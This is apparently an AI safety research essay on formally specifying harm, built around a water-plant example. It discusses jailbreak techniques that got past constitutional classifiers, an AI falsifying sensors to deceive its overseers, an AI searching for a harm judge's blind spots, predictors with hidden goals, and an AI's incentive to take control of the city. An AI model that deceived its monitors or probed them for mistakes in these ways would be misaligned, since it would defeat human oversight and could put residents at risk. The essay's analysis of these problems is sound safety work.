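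The other technique is nondeterminism, in which the model allows a set of possible behaviours and the condition has to hold for all of them, as in Dalrymple's treatment of human decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it also applies to other complex systems. With software, the drafters don't need to know what the flaw is. They can assume that an unverified computer may send any signal its wires can carry, and rely on physical limits, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. But the condition is hard to satisfy when many machines are unverified. If every computer in the city might do anything at any moment, disaster is possible under every plan, including switching the AI off, so the verifier can't approve any of them.

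Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. This seems weak, because an AI pursuing a harmful plan needs to predict only that plan's results, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. Their better answer is that every way of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see those assumptions. A list of interventions is one such assumption. Engineers can use hazard analysis to lengthen the list, but they can't prove that it is complete.

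### Measuring the error

Few high-level models are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, say that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and they measure the error as the largest gap between the two routes:

error = max over i in I and all u of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

L and H are the outcomes in the low-level and high-level models. The context u is everything set from outside the model other than the intervention, such as the state of the river. τ_U translates u for the high-level model, and the definition uses the translation that gives the smallest error. The user chooses the distance d between high-level outcomes and can give no weight to variables nobody cares about.

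Drafters can turn a known limit on the high-level model's error into a safety margin. Suppose the model predicts the residual as a number and is never wrong by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre. If the condition requires a predicted residual between 0.5 and 3.7, the residual in the detailed model must be between 0.2 and 4. A variable that can only be "safe" or "unsafe" allows no such margin, because a prediction is either right or wrong. It is therefore better to keep numbers in the high-level model for as long as possible and apply the label at the end.

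Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average over contexts, or over the different low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Their example is setting a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone could in principle do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will spread the warmth fairly evenly, so it makes sense to give the first method little weight.

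Averaging the error makes less sense when an AI chooses how to carry out the intervention. If the staff normally open the bypass in one hour out of 10,000, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.0001. But an AI that finds the bypass useful could open it every hour, and then the model would be wrong every hour. Another of their measures is safer because it gives the probability, over contexts, of an error above a chosen size under the worst intervention. This treats the weather as random but allows the AI to take any action on the list.

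Errors can also grow when drafters stack several models, for example from chemistry to pipes to bodies. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained without loss. Beckers and colleagues show that an approximation made after an exact abstraction adds only its own error, α. If the approximation comes first, at the lower level, the error is at most k × α, where k measures how strongly the high-level outcome responds to low-level differences. For example, an error of a tenth of a milligram of toxin hardly matters in a model of water flow, but it might change whether a model of the liver predicts a death.

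### When almost any map fits

A small error is reassuring only if the maps are sensible, and some definitions don't guarantee that. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes a framework that permits any map that reaches every high-level state. Beckers and Halpern construct two completely unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, because the only intervention on the list is to do nothing and each model has only one possible context. By that standard, a model of a bakery could be an abstraction of the water plant. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which a high-level model passes the test even after the causal link it was supposed to represent has disappeared, and several odd choices of τ also pass.

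Beckers and Halpern closed these gaps by requiring the match to hold for every distribution of contexts, requiring τ to cover every high-level state, and deriving ω from τ. A larger gap appears when the low-level system is a neural network and the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies a common test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as it would after the corresponding swap in the algorithm. An alignment map, an invertible function applied to the network's activity, determines which part to copy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

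Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem rests on assumptions that are mild for modern networks: the possible inputs are countable, each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because the match appeared even in networks that couldn't do the task. Language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to work out which of two people named in a sentence was receiving something, and only those with at least 160 million ever learned to. With a sufficiently complex map, models of every size matched the algorithm 100% of the time even before training, when their weights were random. A small untrained network matched a different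 algorithm more than 80% of the time. With linear maps, only the fully trained language model came close to a perfect match. One algorithm stayed at around 50% with every type of map, probably because the maps were still too simple for it.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. The experiments are harder to dismiss because the researchers measured the matches on held-out test data.

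Suppose the drafters of a safety condition search a learned world model for the concept "the water is safe" and train a flexible map until it gives the right answer in every test month. The map may have computed the answer itself, and an untrained network might have passed the same test. The verifier would then check plans against a quantity that has little to do with how the model represents water. If an AI helps to choose the map, it also has an incentive to choose one that lets its own plans pass. An easy precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and reject the method if that succeeds too.

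Another precaution is to restrict the map in advance. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, which gives some support to the usual restriction to linear maps. But small recurrent networks use non-linear representations, and some neuroscientists think that even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. The conditions for natural latents restrict the choice differently, by requiring separate parts of the world to reveal the concept.

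A written bridging relation avoids most of this trouble. Toxicologists can use separate evidence to decide that a residual between 0.2 and 4 counts as safe, before anyone knows which plans will pass. Nobody has adjusted the rule to make two models agree, so their agreement is informative. This is probably the best technical argument for Dalrymple's preference for human-readable relations.

### Learning abstractions from data

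Writing every relation by hand would be slow, so researchers have begun to learn them from data. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) takes two given causal models and looks for the linear τ with the lowest worst-case error across a range of environments. Earlier methods used only the environment that the data came from. With noise added to all the test data, the new method's error on images of coloured digits was 48.2, compared with 470.7 for the best earlier method. On data from battery manufacturing it was 268.4 compared with 320.2, a small gain given that both figures varied by more than 140 between runs. The new method's errors are for whichever robustness setting turned out best. With the setting that the paper's theory recommends, they were 215.0 on the digits and 297.2 on the battery data. In simulations with linear equations and no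 noise, the method did slightly worse than a competing method.

The user has to supply both causal graphs, the list of interventions and the map ω. Felekis and colleagues report that the method tolerated it when they assigned some interventions to the wrong high-level counterparts, but all of those interventions were still on the list.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, attempt the harder task of learning the high-level model from low-level data alone. They tested their method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 low-level variables and 3 to 8 high-level ones. The average correlation between the learned variables and the true ones was 0.83 over 13 experiments, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.63 when the relations both into and out of the high-level variables were non-linear. Even 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because in the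 experiments where they give a comparison, the true variables still scored between 0.64 and 0.70 after the researchers deliberately mixed them together.

The method assumes that each high-level variable has "anchors", meaning at least one low-level variable that affects only that high-level variable and at least one that is affected only by it. A chlorine sensor might be an anchor for dosing. An anchor for "poisoned" is harder to think of, since most symptoms of poisoning have other causes too. Methods like this look promising as a way to suggest relations for experts to examine. However, they are far less accurate than a condition against rare disasters needs to be, and they don't address an AI that searches for actions that break the abstraction.

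### Whether physical grounding lasts

Dalrymple proposes dealing with a changing world by basing the relations on physics. In the 2023 list, he argues that physical phenomena are likely to be robust even if AI changes the world dramatically, and that scientific explanations of them are also robust, and compact enough for people to understand.

A model of the plant's control panel treats the bypass valve, the forgotten factory connection and a hose through a window as three different interventions, and someone has to think of each one. A model of fluid flow treats them all as water moving from higher pressure to lower. It still has to include the pipe layout, but it doesn't need a new law for each route. Even if an AI opens valves in unexpected combinations, it can't change how chlorine reacts with bacteria.

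Describing the world in terms of physics also makes an ontological crisis less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a scale from 0 to 5, and put those formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws at level 4. They acknowledge that physics is unfinished, but think current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, makes no difference to today's AI systems. The specification would have to require the system to stay within the domains where the theories hold.

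However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People have to infer those facts from data, and some of them can change. Suppose AI-designed factories upstream start to release a new toxic compound that chlorine doesn't break down. Every equation about chlorine remains correct and the residual stays at 1 milligram per litre, but the residents are poisoned. The bridging relation between this residual and safe water depended on microbes being the main threat.

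The drafters can reduce this risk by extending the chain as far as the residents' bodies, so that "safe" refers to what happens in livers and kidneys instead of what is in the pipe. This makes the relation more durable, but it also makes the model much harder to build. Dalrymple and colleagues expect producing and verifying models based on physical law to be immensely difficult computationally. They suggest joining approximate models, as science does when it treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. But each join is another abstraction, valid only for its own list of interventions. For example, a model of pipe flow that assumes intact pipes is no longer valid once the AI raises the pressure enough to burst one.

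Dalrymple's argument therefore seems right about mechanisms but only partly right about the words used in high-level descriptions. We can tie "dead" to physical facts much more firmly than "injured", because doctors often decide case by case whether someone is injured, and nobody has written down the full rule.

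## Letting a trained model judge whether harm has occurred

Doctors have judged millions of cases of injury and illness. The drafters could train a neural network on such cases and use it to determine which states count as harm, instead of writing a bridging relation by hand.

They could use the network as a predicate inside a formal condition. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 4 of their scale. At the plant, the condition might be:

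J(x) > 0.5 for at most 50 residents during the month

Here x describes a resident's simulated body, including the toxins in the blood and the state of the liver. J is a network trained on doctors' records that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a doctor would call the resident poisoned. The specification expresses "at most 50" and "during the month" in ordinary logic and uses J to define "poisoned".

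Alternatively, a language model could read the sentence "the residents are not poisoned" alongside a description of a plan, and return a verdict or a probability (level 2). Nobody has to define the terms, and the model can consider details that no formula includes.

Either way, the guarantee gets weaker. A proof that uses a written relation shows that the world model never reaches a state the rule forbids, while a proof that uses a network covers only the network's output. If J gives low scores to a toxin missing from the records, the proof can be correct and the water can still poison people. With a large language model, no verifier can yet prove even that much about every plan someone might describe, so people have to rely on tests.

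Collecting more labels does not necessarily solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data about human preferences, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

### Withholding outputs that raise the odds of harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates several interpretations of a harm together. Its central component is a predictor, Q, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes Q towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of prior beliefs.

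The dataset keeps claims separate from facts. If a newspaper reports that the water is clean, the dataset records only that the newspaper made this claim. "The water is clean" becomes a hypothesis that might explain the report. Users can then ask Q whether the water is clean, rather than what people would write about it.

The people who deploy the system state the harmful event, H, in ordinary words, such as "the water poisons more than 50 residents". They don't have to define "poisons", because Q is supposed to spread its probability over the plausible meanings. Before releasing an output, the system calculates how much the release would raise the log-odds of H:

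Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and c is the context. Releasing and withholding are interventions, so the formula compares what each would cause. If Δ is at or above a threshold α, the system withholds the output.

Suppose the plant's AI proposes to open the valve to a backup reservoir, and "poisons" has two plausible readings. On the narrow reading, it means making someone ill enough to need hospital treatment, and the chance of H is 0.1% whether or not the valve opens. On the broad reading, it means giving someone more than a safe dose, and opening the valve raises the chance of H from 0.1% to 2%. With α = 1, the decision depends on how much weight Q gives the broad reading.

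| Weight on the broad reading | Chance of H, valve shut | Chance of H, valve open | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | Release |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.195% | 0.67 | Release |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.67% | 1.91 | Withhold |

A worrying interpretation can therefore stop a plan even if Q assigns it a lower probability than a harmless one, as long as that probability is high enough. Bengio and colleagues assume that a well-trained Q will not confidently rule out the meaning people intended. They give informal arguments for this assumption and say developers should test it.

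Because the rule uses log-odds, it responds to relative changes in risk. The system would withhold an output that raises the chance of H from one in a million to three in a million (Δ = 1.1), but allow one that raises it from 10% to 20% (Δ = 0.81). Drafters who expect a high background risk would also need to limit the absolute increase.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose α is 0.01 and each of the plant's 720 decisions raises the log-odds by 0.009. If the increases add up, the total is 6.48, which multiplies the odds by about 650 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into about one in 1,500. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole deployment. They acknowledge that the rule for single outputs does not enforce this limit. One remedy is to divide A_safe among the decisions. If A_safe is 1, each decision could raise the log-odds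 by about 0.0014. This works only if someone can show how the separate increases combine.

The rule also depends on withholding being the cautious choice. A plant that withheld every dosing command would send out untreated water, so its designers would need a safer default, such as handing control to the staff.

### What the theorem assumes

A guardrail of this kind is only as good as Q's estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues were mainly concerned that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals, which would underestimate harm whenever doing so served them. They call a predictor dangerous if the system, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. The ideal posterior determines that increase, not the predictor's own estimates. Their theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

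P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by training loss, which measures how far each one is from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

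The proof takes only a few lines, and the theorem formally requires little more than that a finite C exists. A useful guarantee depends on further assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every group, so R is tiny.
- Training does not happen to favour them, so C is modest. To support this, developers must never reward or select a predictor for what its outputs cause in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results.
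- A perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The total increase in risk would then stay within A_safe.
- The data are good enough for the ideal posterior to recognise the hazard. The theorem measures safety against that posterior, which could itself be wrong about a new toxin.

The argument that R is tiny relies on the harm requiring many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail protects 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming them would take 100 wrong judgements per user. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

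At the plant, the mistakes could easily be related, because a predictor that wrongly treats one compound as harmless would make the same error every hour. Opening the valve to a contaminated reservoir takes only one bad decision, so the same calculation gives 1%. The argument is more convincing for the slow manipulation of many people, which is otherwise among the hardest catastrophes to specify.

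Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining H well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is acceptable because only the guardrail uses it, and Q never receives a reward for avoiding H.

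### Measured performance

Nobody has built this predictor at the scale envisaged in the theory, but simpler models that judge harm are now widely used to protect commercial chatbots. An early example was a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained in 2022 to filter out story continuations in which someone got hurt.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a practical example of a condition written in ordinary language. People write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, and developers train a classifier on artificial examples based on those rules. The classifier is then used to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. According to Anthropic, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

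Attackers got around those classifiers by hiding a forbidden question in fragments across a computer program, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with classifiers that read each answer together with its question. They invited people to attack four systems by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious success if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

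| System | Attempts | Serious successes | Refusals in ordinary use | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. It takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier. This clearly reduces computation, but one success in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show which system is harder to break.

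The number of false alarms depends heavily on where developers set the threshold. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" unusually large for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters also kept independent testers from fully evaluating the model.

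Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier on them, cutting these diversions by about 85%. Experts could comment on the rules because they were in ordinary language. But the rules affect the classifier only through training, so Anthropic still had to test whether the retrained classifier would catch harmful requests.

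A model can also assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's replies with an instruction asking for a short safety assessment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both models miss. At the plant, a 1% false-positive rate would stop about seven harmless decisions a month.

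The plant needs a judge that can assess a whole trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes one that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained for AI agents. The test set has 500 artificial records of agents using software tools, half of them unsafe. The most accurate version classified 92.8% correctly, missing 11 of the 250 unsafe records and wrongly flagging about 25 of the safe ones. LlamaGuard3-8B, a widely used chat filter, caught only 17 of the unsafe records because it often missed dangerous intermediate steps. On another benchmark, versions of AgentDoG were right at most 81.1% of the time and identified the type of real-world harm correctly at most 59.2% of the time.

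### Why text is easier than bodies

A person can tell whether an answer about nerve gas contains dangerous instructions just by reading it. But a log of the plant's commands does not show whether anyone is ill. In the earlier bypass example, the dosing commands were ordinary, so a judge that read only the dosing log would have had no evidence of harm.

Even with advice, whether it is harmful depends on facts outside the text. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, since the same advice can help one person and injure another. At the plant, a language model would have to work out what a valve does, where the water goes and how much of it people drink. It would then be predicting physical effects, which is the world model's role, as well as interpreting "poisoned", and an error in either task could lead to a wrong verdict.

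The tests also use different evidence from what the plant would need. For AgentDoG's test set, four language models labelled the records, and people then reviewed all 227 records on which the models disagreed and a fifth of the rest. The tests involved no actual illness to compare with the labels. GPT-5.2 was both a labeller and one of the judges tested, so its 90% accuracy partly measures agreement with labels it helped produce.

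Filters against misuse also detect harmful requests, which is different from detecting harm that an AI causes by accident. Anthropic lists digital sabotage of water systems among the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block. A classifier that recognises a request to poison a city may still miss the danger when an AI opens the wrong valve while trying to save money.

To test a model that judges physical harm, researchers would need cases in which they know what happened to people's bodies. Records of past outbreaks could provide some, though they contain few disasters. A simulation could provide many more, but these would be only as accurate as the simulation itself.

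### When people believe the sensors

A more basic problem is that labels can be wrong because the people who provide them have been deceived. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI may have information that people lack, and people can't easily train it to report that information if they can't tell when its reports are wrong.

Suppose a person or the AI itself has falsified the plant's water sensors. The readings look normal while contaminated water flows through the pipes. The AI's internal model may represent both the contamination and the false readings, but the staff see only the readings and label the month safe. Training on their labels could produce either of two kinds of judge.

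| What happened | Staff's label | Judge that reports the state of the water | Judge that predicts what the staff believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water, honest sensors | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Contaminated water, honest sensors | Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| Contaminated water, falsified sensors | Safe | Poisoned | Safe |

If 50 of 10,000 labelled months are of the kind in the last row, the judge that reports the state of the water fails to match 50 labels. Training therefore favours the judge that predicts what the staff believe, which matches them all. Removing those months from the training data would make the two judges equally accurate, so training would favour neither. More data of the same kind would not help, because the judges differ only where people are mistaken.

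This is worse than an ordinary gap in the data, because an AI that has to satisfy the second judge can do so by deceiving the staff. It is a practical case of the pointers problem, since the drafters meant to refer to the water but referred to opinions about it instead.

Simulation avoids some of the difficulty because the drafters know the true state of the simulated water. They can contaminate it, falsify the sensors to show clean water, and still label the month poisoned. Training on such examples discourages the judge from relying on the readings alone. However, the examples cover only the kinds of tampering the drafters thought to simulate, and the judge might learn to recognise those instead of the contamination.

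*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Redwood Research, 2023) makes the problem testable with four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. A detector must distinguish cases where it happened from cases where tampering made every measurement positive. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

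Bengio and colleagues' more recent approach makes the predictor's reasoning explicit. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for the data, such as "the sensor is faulty" or "the water is contaminated". Q assigns each statement a probability, which feeds into the final answer. Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true as a separate statement. If Q relied on a plausible explanation that did not support its conclusion, its probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalise the inconsistency.

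For this to work at the plant, the engineers would have to record each reading as something a sensor reported. The proposal allows direct measurements to enter the dataset as facts, but if the engineers enter "chlorine at outlet 3 is 1 milligram per litre" as a fact, they accept the false reading. Entering "sensor 3 reported 1 milligram per litre" instead lets Q infer that the sensor is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues say that this only partly solves the problem, because a network might contain information that it cannot express in words. They argue that their theorem does not need a full solution, because a hidden goal would either show up in the explanations or require coordinated errors of a kind they expect to be rare. That argument addresses a predictor that conceals what it has learned, but it does not help if the predictor has learned something false from bad data.

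### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A low average error rate is as misleading for a judge as it is for a high-level model, because the AI chooses which plans the judge sees. Suppose a judge misses one harmful plan in 10,000. It will stop nearly all harmful plans that arise by accident, but if an AI generates 100,000 harmful plans and keeps those that pass, about ten will get through. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend any harm. If contaminated water is cheaper and the AI searches for the cheapest plan the judge accepts, it will tend to find the judge's mistakes, as Goodhart's law predicts.

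The results for the constitutional classifiers depended heavily on how people searched for jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single jailbreak that made the system with two full classifiers answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known bypass in over 99% of cases, but this is limited evidence of how it would perform against a bypass that nobody has found yet.

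Supporters of learned judges can reply that stricter thresholds make the search much harder. If a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate to one in ten million, 100,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of finding a miss. Redwood's 2022 work was somewhat encouraging, because the researchers could set very strict thresholds without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. The loss can be much greater when harmless and dangerous requests look alike, as Fable 5's safety margin shows.

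Using several judges or several interpretations of the harm can also help, because a plan has to get past all of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and their external classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The benefit shrinks when the judges share a weakness. Ten judges that learned from the same staff's labels could all accept the same falsified sensor data. Several interpretations of "poisoned" do not help if they all depend on a false belief about what is in the water.

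The Bayesian proposal does not yet cover this kind of search. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident errors become rare on the questions users ask, but an AI trying to get a plan approved may ask unusual ones. They leave deliberately misleading queries, and the safety of agents built around the predictor, to future work. Their theorem gives a reason to expect that the judge is not working against people, but it does not establish that the judge would stay accurate if another AI working against people tried to mislead it.

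The plant's designers can make the search harder by limiting how often the AI may consult the judge and by hiding the judge's scores. With one submission per decision, the AI gets 720 attempts a month. If every submission were harmful and the judge missed one in 10,000, the chance that at least one would pass is about 7%, compared with near certainty for 100,000 attempts. This protection disappears if the AI can predict the judge's verdicts well enough to search without consulting it.

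## Telling what the AI causes from what would have happened anyway

Even a judge that always identified correctly who was ill could not tell whether the AI was responsible. The drafters have to choose between two similar-sounding conditions, "no mass poisoning occurs" and "the AI causes no mass poisoning".

The first condition is simpler because it refers only to what happens in the city. But it could fail however well the AI runs the plant, for example if a factory upstream spills a solvent into the river or someone breaks into a reservoir. An AI with enough power could lower these risks by closing the factory and keeping people off the streets near the reservoirs. The more of the city it controlled, the more likely it would be to satisfy the condition. The second condition removes most of this incentive to take control, but nobody can check it without a definition of causing harm.

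*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If the assistant maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance, it never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. With a large enough penalty it cancels the investment, because its objective counts the market's losses the same way as losses the assistant causes. If a large penalty applies only to losses that the assistant causes, it makes the trade and leaves the rest of the investment alone.

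They also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild assumptions, the way outcomes follow from actions can always change so that an AI maximising such an objective does needless harm, even if it is retrained in the new environment. Harm is needless here if another action would have served the user at least as well and harmed them less.

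### Two definitions of causing harm

On the account of harm that most philosophers in the field accept, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the AI took, x is the situation and y is the outcome. ā is a default action that people choose for comparison, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from ā. U is the person's utility, a measure of how well off they are. The sum runs over every y*, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out cases where the default would have been worse for the person.

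Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so you can't tell the drugs apart by their survival rates. Compared with no treatment, drug A has an expected harm of 0, since anyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Drug B has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without treatment.

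Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, in place of a default action. On their definition, an action a with outcome o harms a person if there are an alternative action a′ and an outcome o′ such that:

H1: U(o) < d

H2: a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′, and U(o) < U(o′)

In the technical sense used here, a caused o if replacing a with a′ in the causal model, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, results in o′. If the set is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether o would have happened but for a. Holding variables fixed matters when one cause acts before another can. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack, so by the ordinary test it did not harm him. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball killed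 nobody, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

Strict harm also requires that simply switching to a′ would not have left the person worse off. If a self-driving car hits a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and its only alternative was to do nothing, it harms its driver, but not strictly. That verdict can change if the car could also have alerted the driver.

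### Five cases at the plant

Let a resident's utility be 1 if healthy and 0 if poisoned. For counterfactual harm, the default action is whatever the staff's handbook prescribes. For causal harm, the default utility is 1, since we assume every resident can expect to be healthy.

- **Upstream spill.** A factory releases a solvent that no sensor detects. The AI keeps drawing water from the river, as the handbook prescribes, although a clean reservoir is available.
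- **Pre-emption.** Against the handbook, the AI opens the valve to a contaminated reservoir, and people fall ill. Soon afterwards a main breaks, which would have let in the same toxin.
- **Simultaneous causes.** The valve opens and the main breaks at the same moment, and either alone would have made people just as ill.
- **Failure to warn.** The AI's data show lead coming from old pipes inside people's houses. It could ask the staff to issue a warning but doesn't, and the handbook says nothing about house pipes.
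- **Benefit elsewhere.** There is clean water for only half the city. The handbook sends it north, which would have left 200 people ill in the south. The AI sends it south, and 60 people fall ill in the north.

| Case | Counterfactual harm | Causal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream spill | None | Yes |
| Pre-emption | None, unless the calculation excludes effects that pass through the other cause | Yes |
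| Simultaneous causes | None | None from the AI's action alone |
| Failure to warn | None | Yes, if a warning would have worked |
| Benefit elsewhere | 60 people harmed, but none if the city counts as one person | 60 people harmed; for the city as one person, harm but not strict harm |

In the upstream spill, the AI does what the handbook prescribes, so the formula for counterfactual harm compares its action with itself and gives 0. Beckers and colleagues object to this, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If prescribing it was the default, the formula again gives 0. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that to find out whether the medicine is harmful, one should compare it with no treatment. Likewise, if the drafters made the clean reservoir the default, then by the formula, the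 AI would have harmed everyone who fell ill.

Causal harm has the opposite weakness. It counts an outcome below the default utility against the AI if any available action would have prevented it, and a more capable AI has more available actions. If the AI could have bought the factory or had its managers arrested, its failure to do so also counts as a cause of the illnesses. For a sufficiently powerful AI, "cause no mass poisoning" becomes almost the same condition as "let no mass poisoning occur", and the AI again has an incentive to control the city. A default action fixed in advance avoids this, which is a strong reason to prefer it for a capable AI.

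The two definitions also differ over which facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues can find harm in the pre-emption case by excluding the AI's effect on whether the broken main poisons anyone, but the drafters have to decide when to do this. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Their own definition lets any variables be held fixed, which can produce false alarms. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death.

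Under either definition, the AI's action alone does not count as harmful when two sufficient causes coincide. On the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the valve and the broken main together caused the illness, and the AI's action was only part of that cause. An AI could exploit this by skipping precautions whenever some other failure was about to cause the same damage. The drafters can prevent this by also prohibiting actions that are part of a cause.

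How we judge the failure to warn depends on what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, with one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in both cases, but only the American waiter falls below the default. Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage. It also means that people must decide which duties apply before a verifier can start checking a specification.

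The last case shows why the drafters should calculate harm for each resident before adding it up. If utility is the number of healthy residents, the AI's choice has a net benefit of 140 and no counterfactual harm. If harm is calculated person by person, the same choice harms 60 people, which is above the threshold of 50 in the catastrophe predicate. The drafters cannot use either formula to settle the moral question of whether a specification should forbid saving 200 people when doing so harms 60 others.

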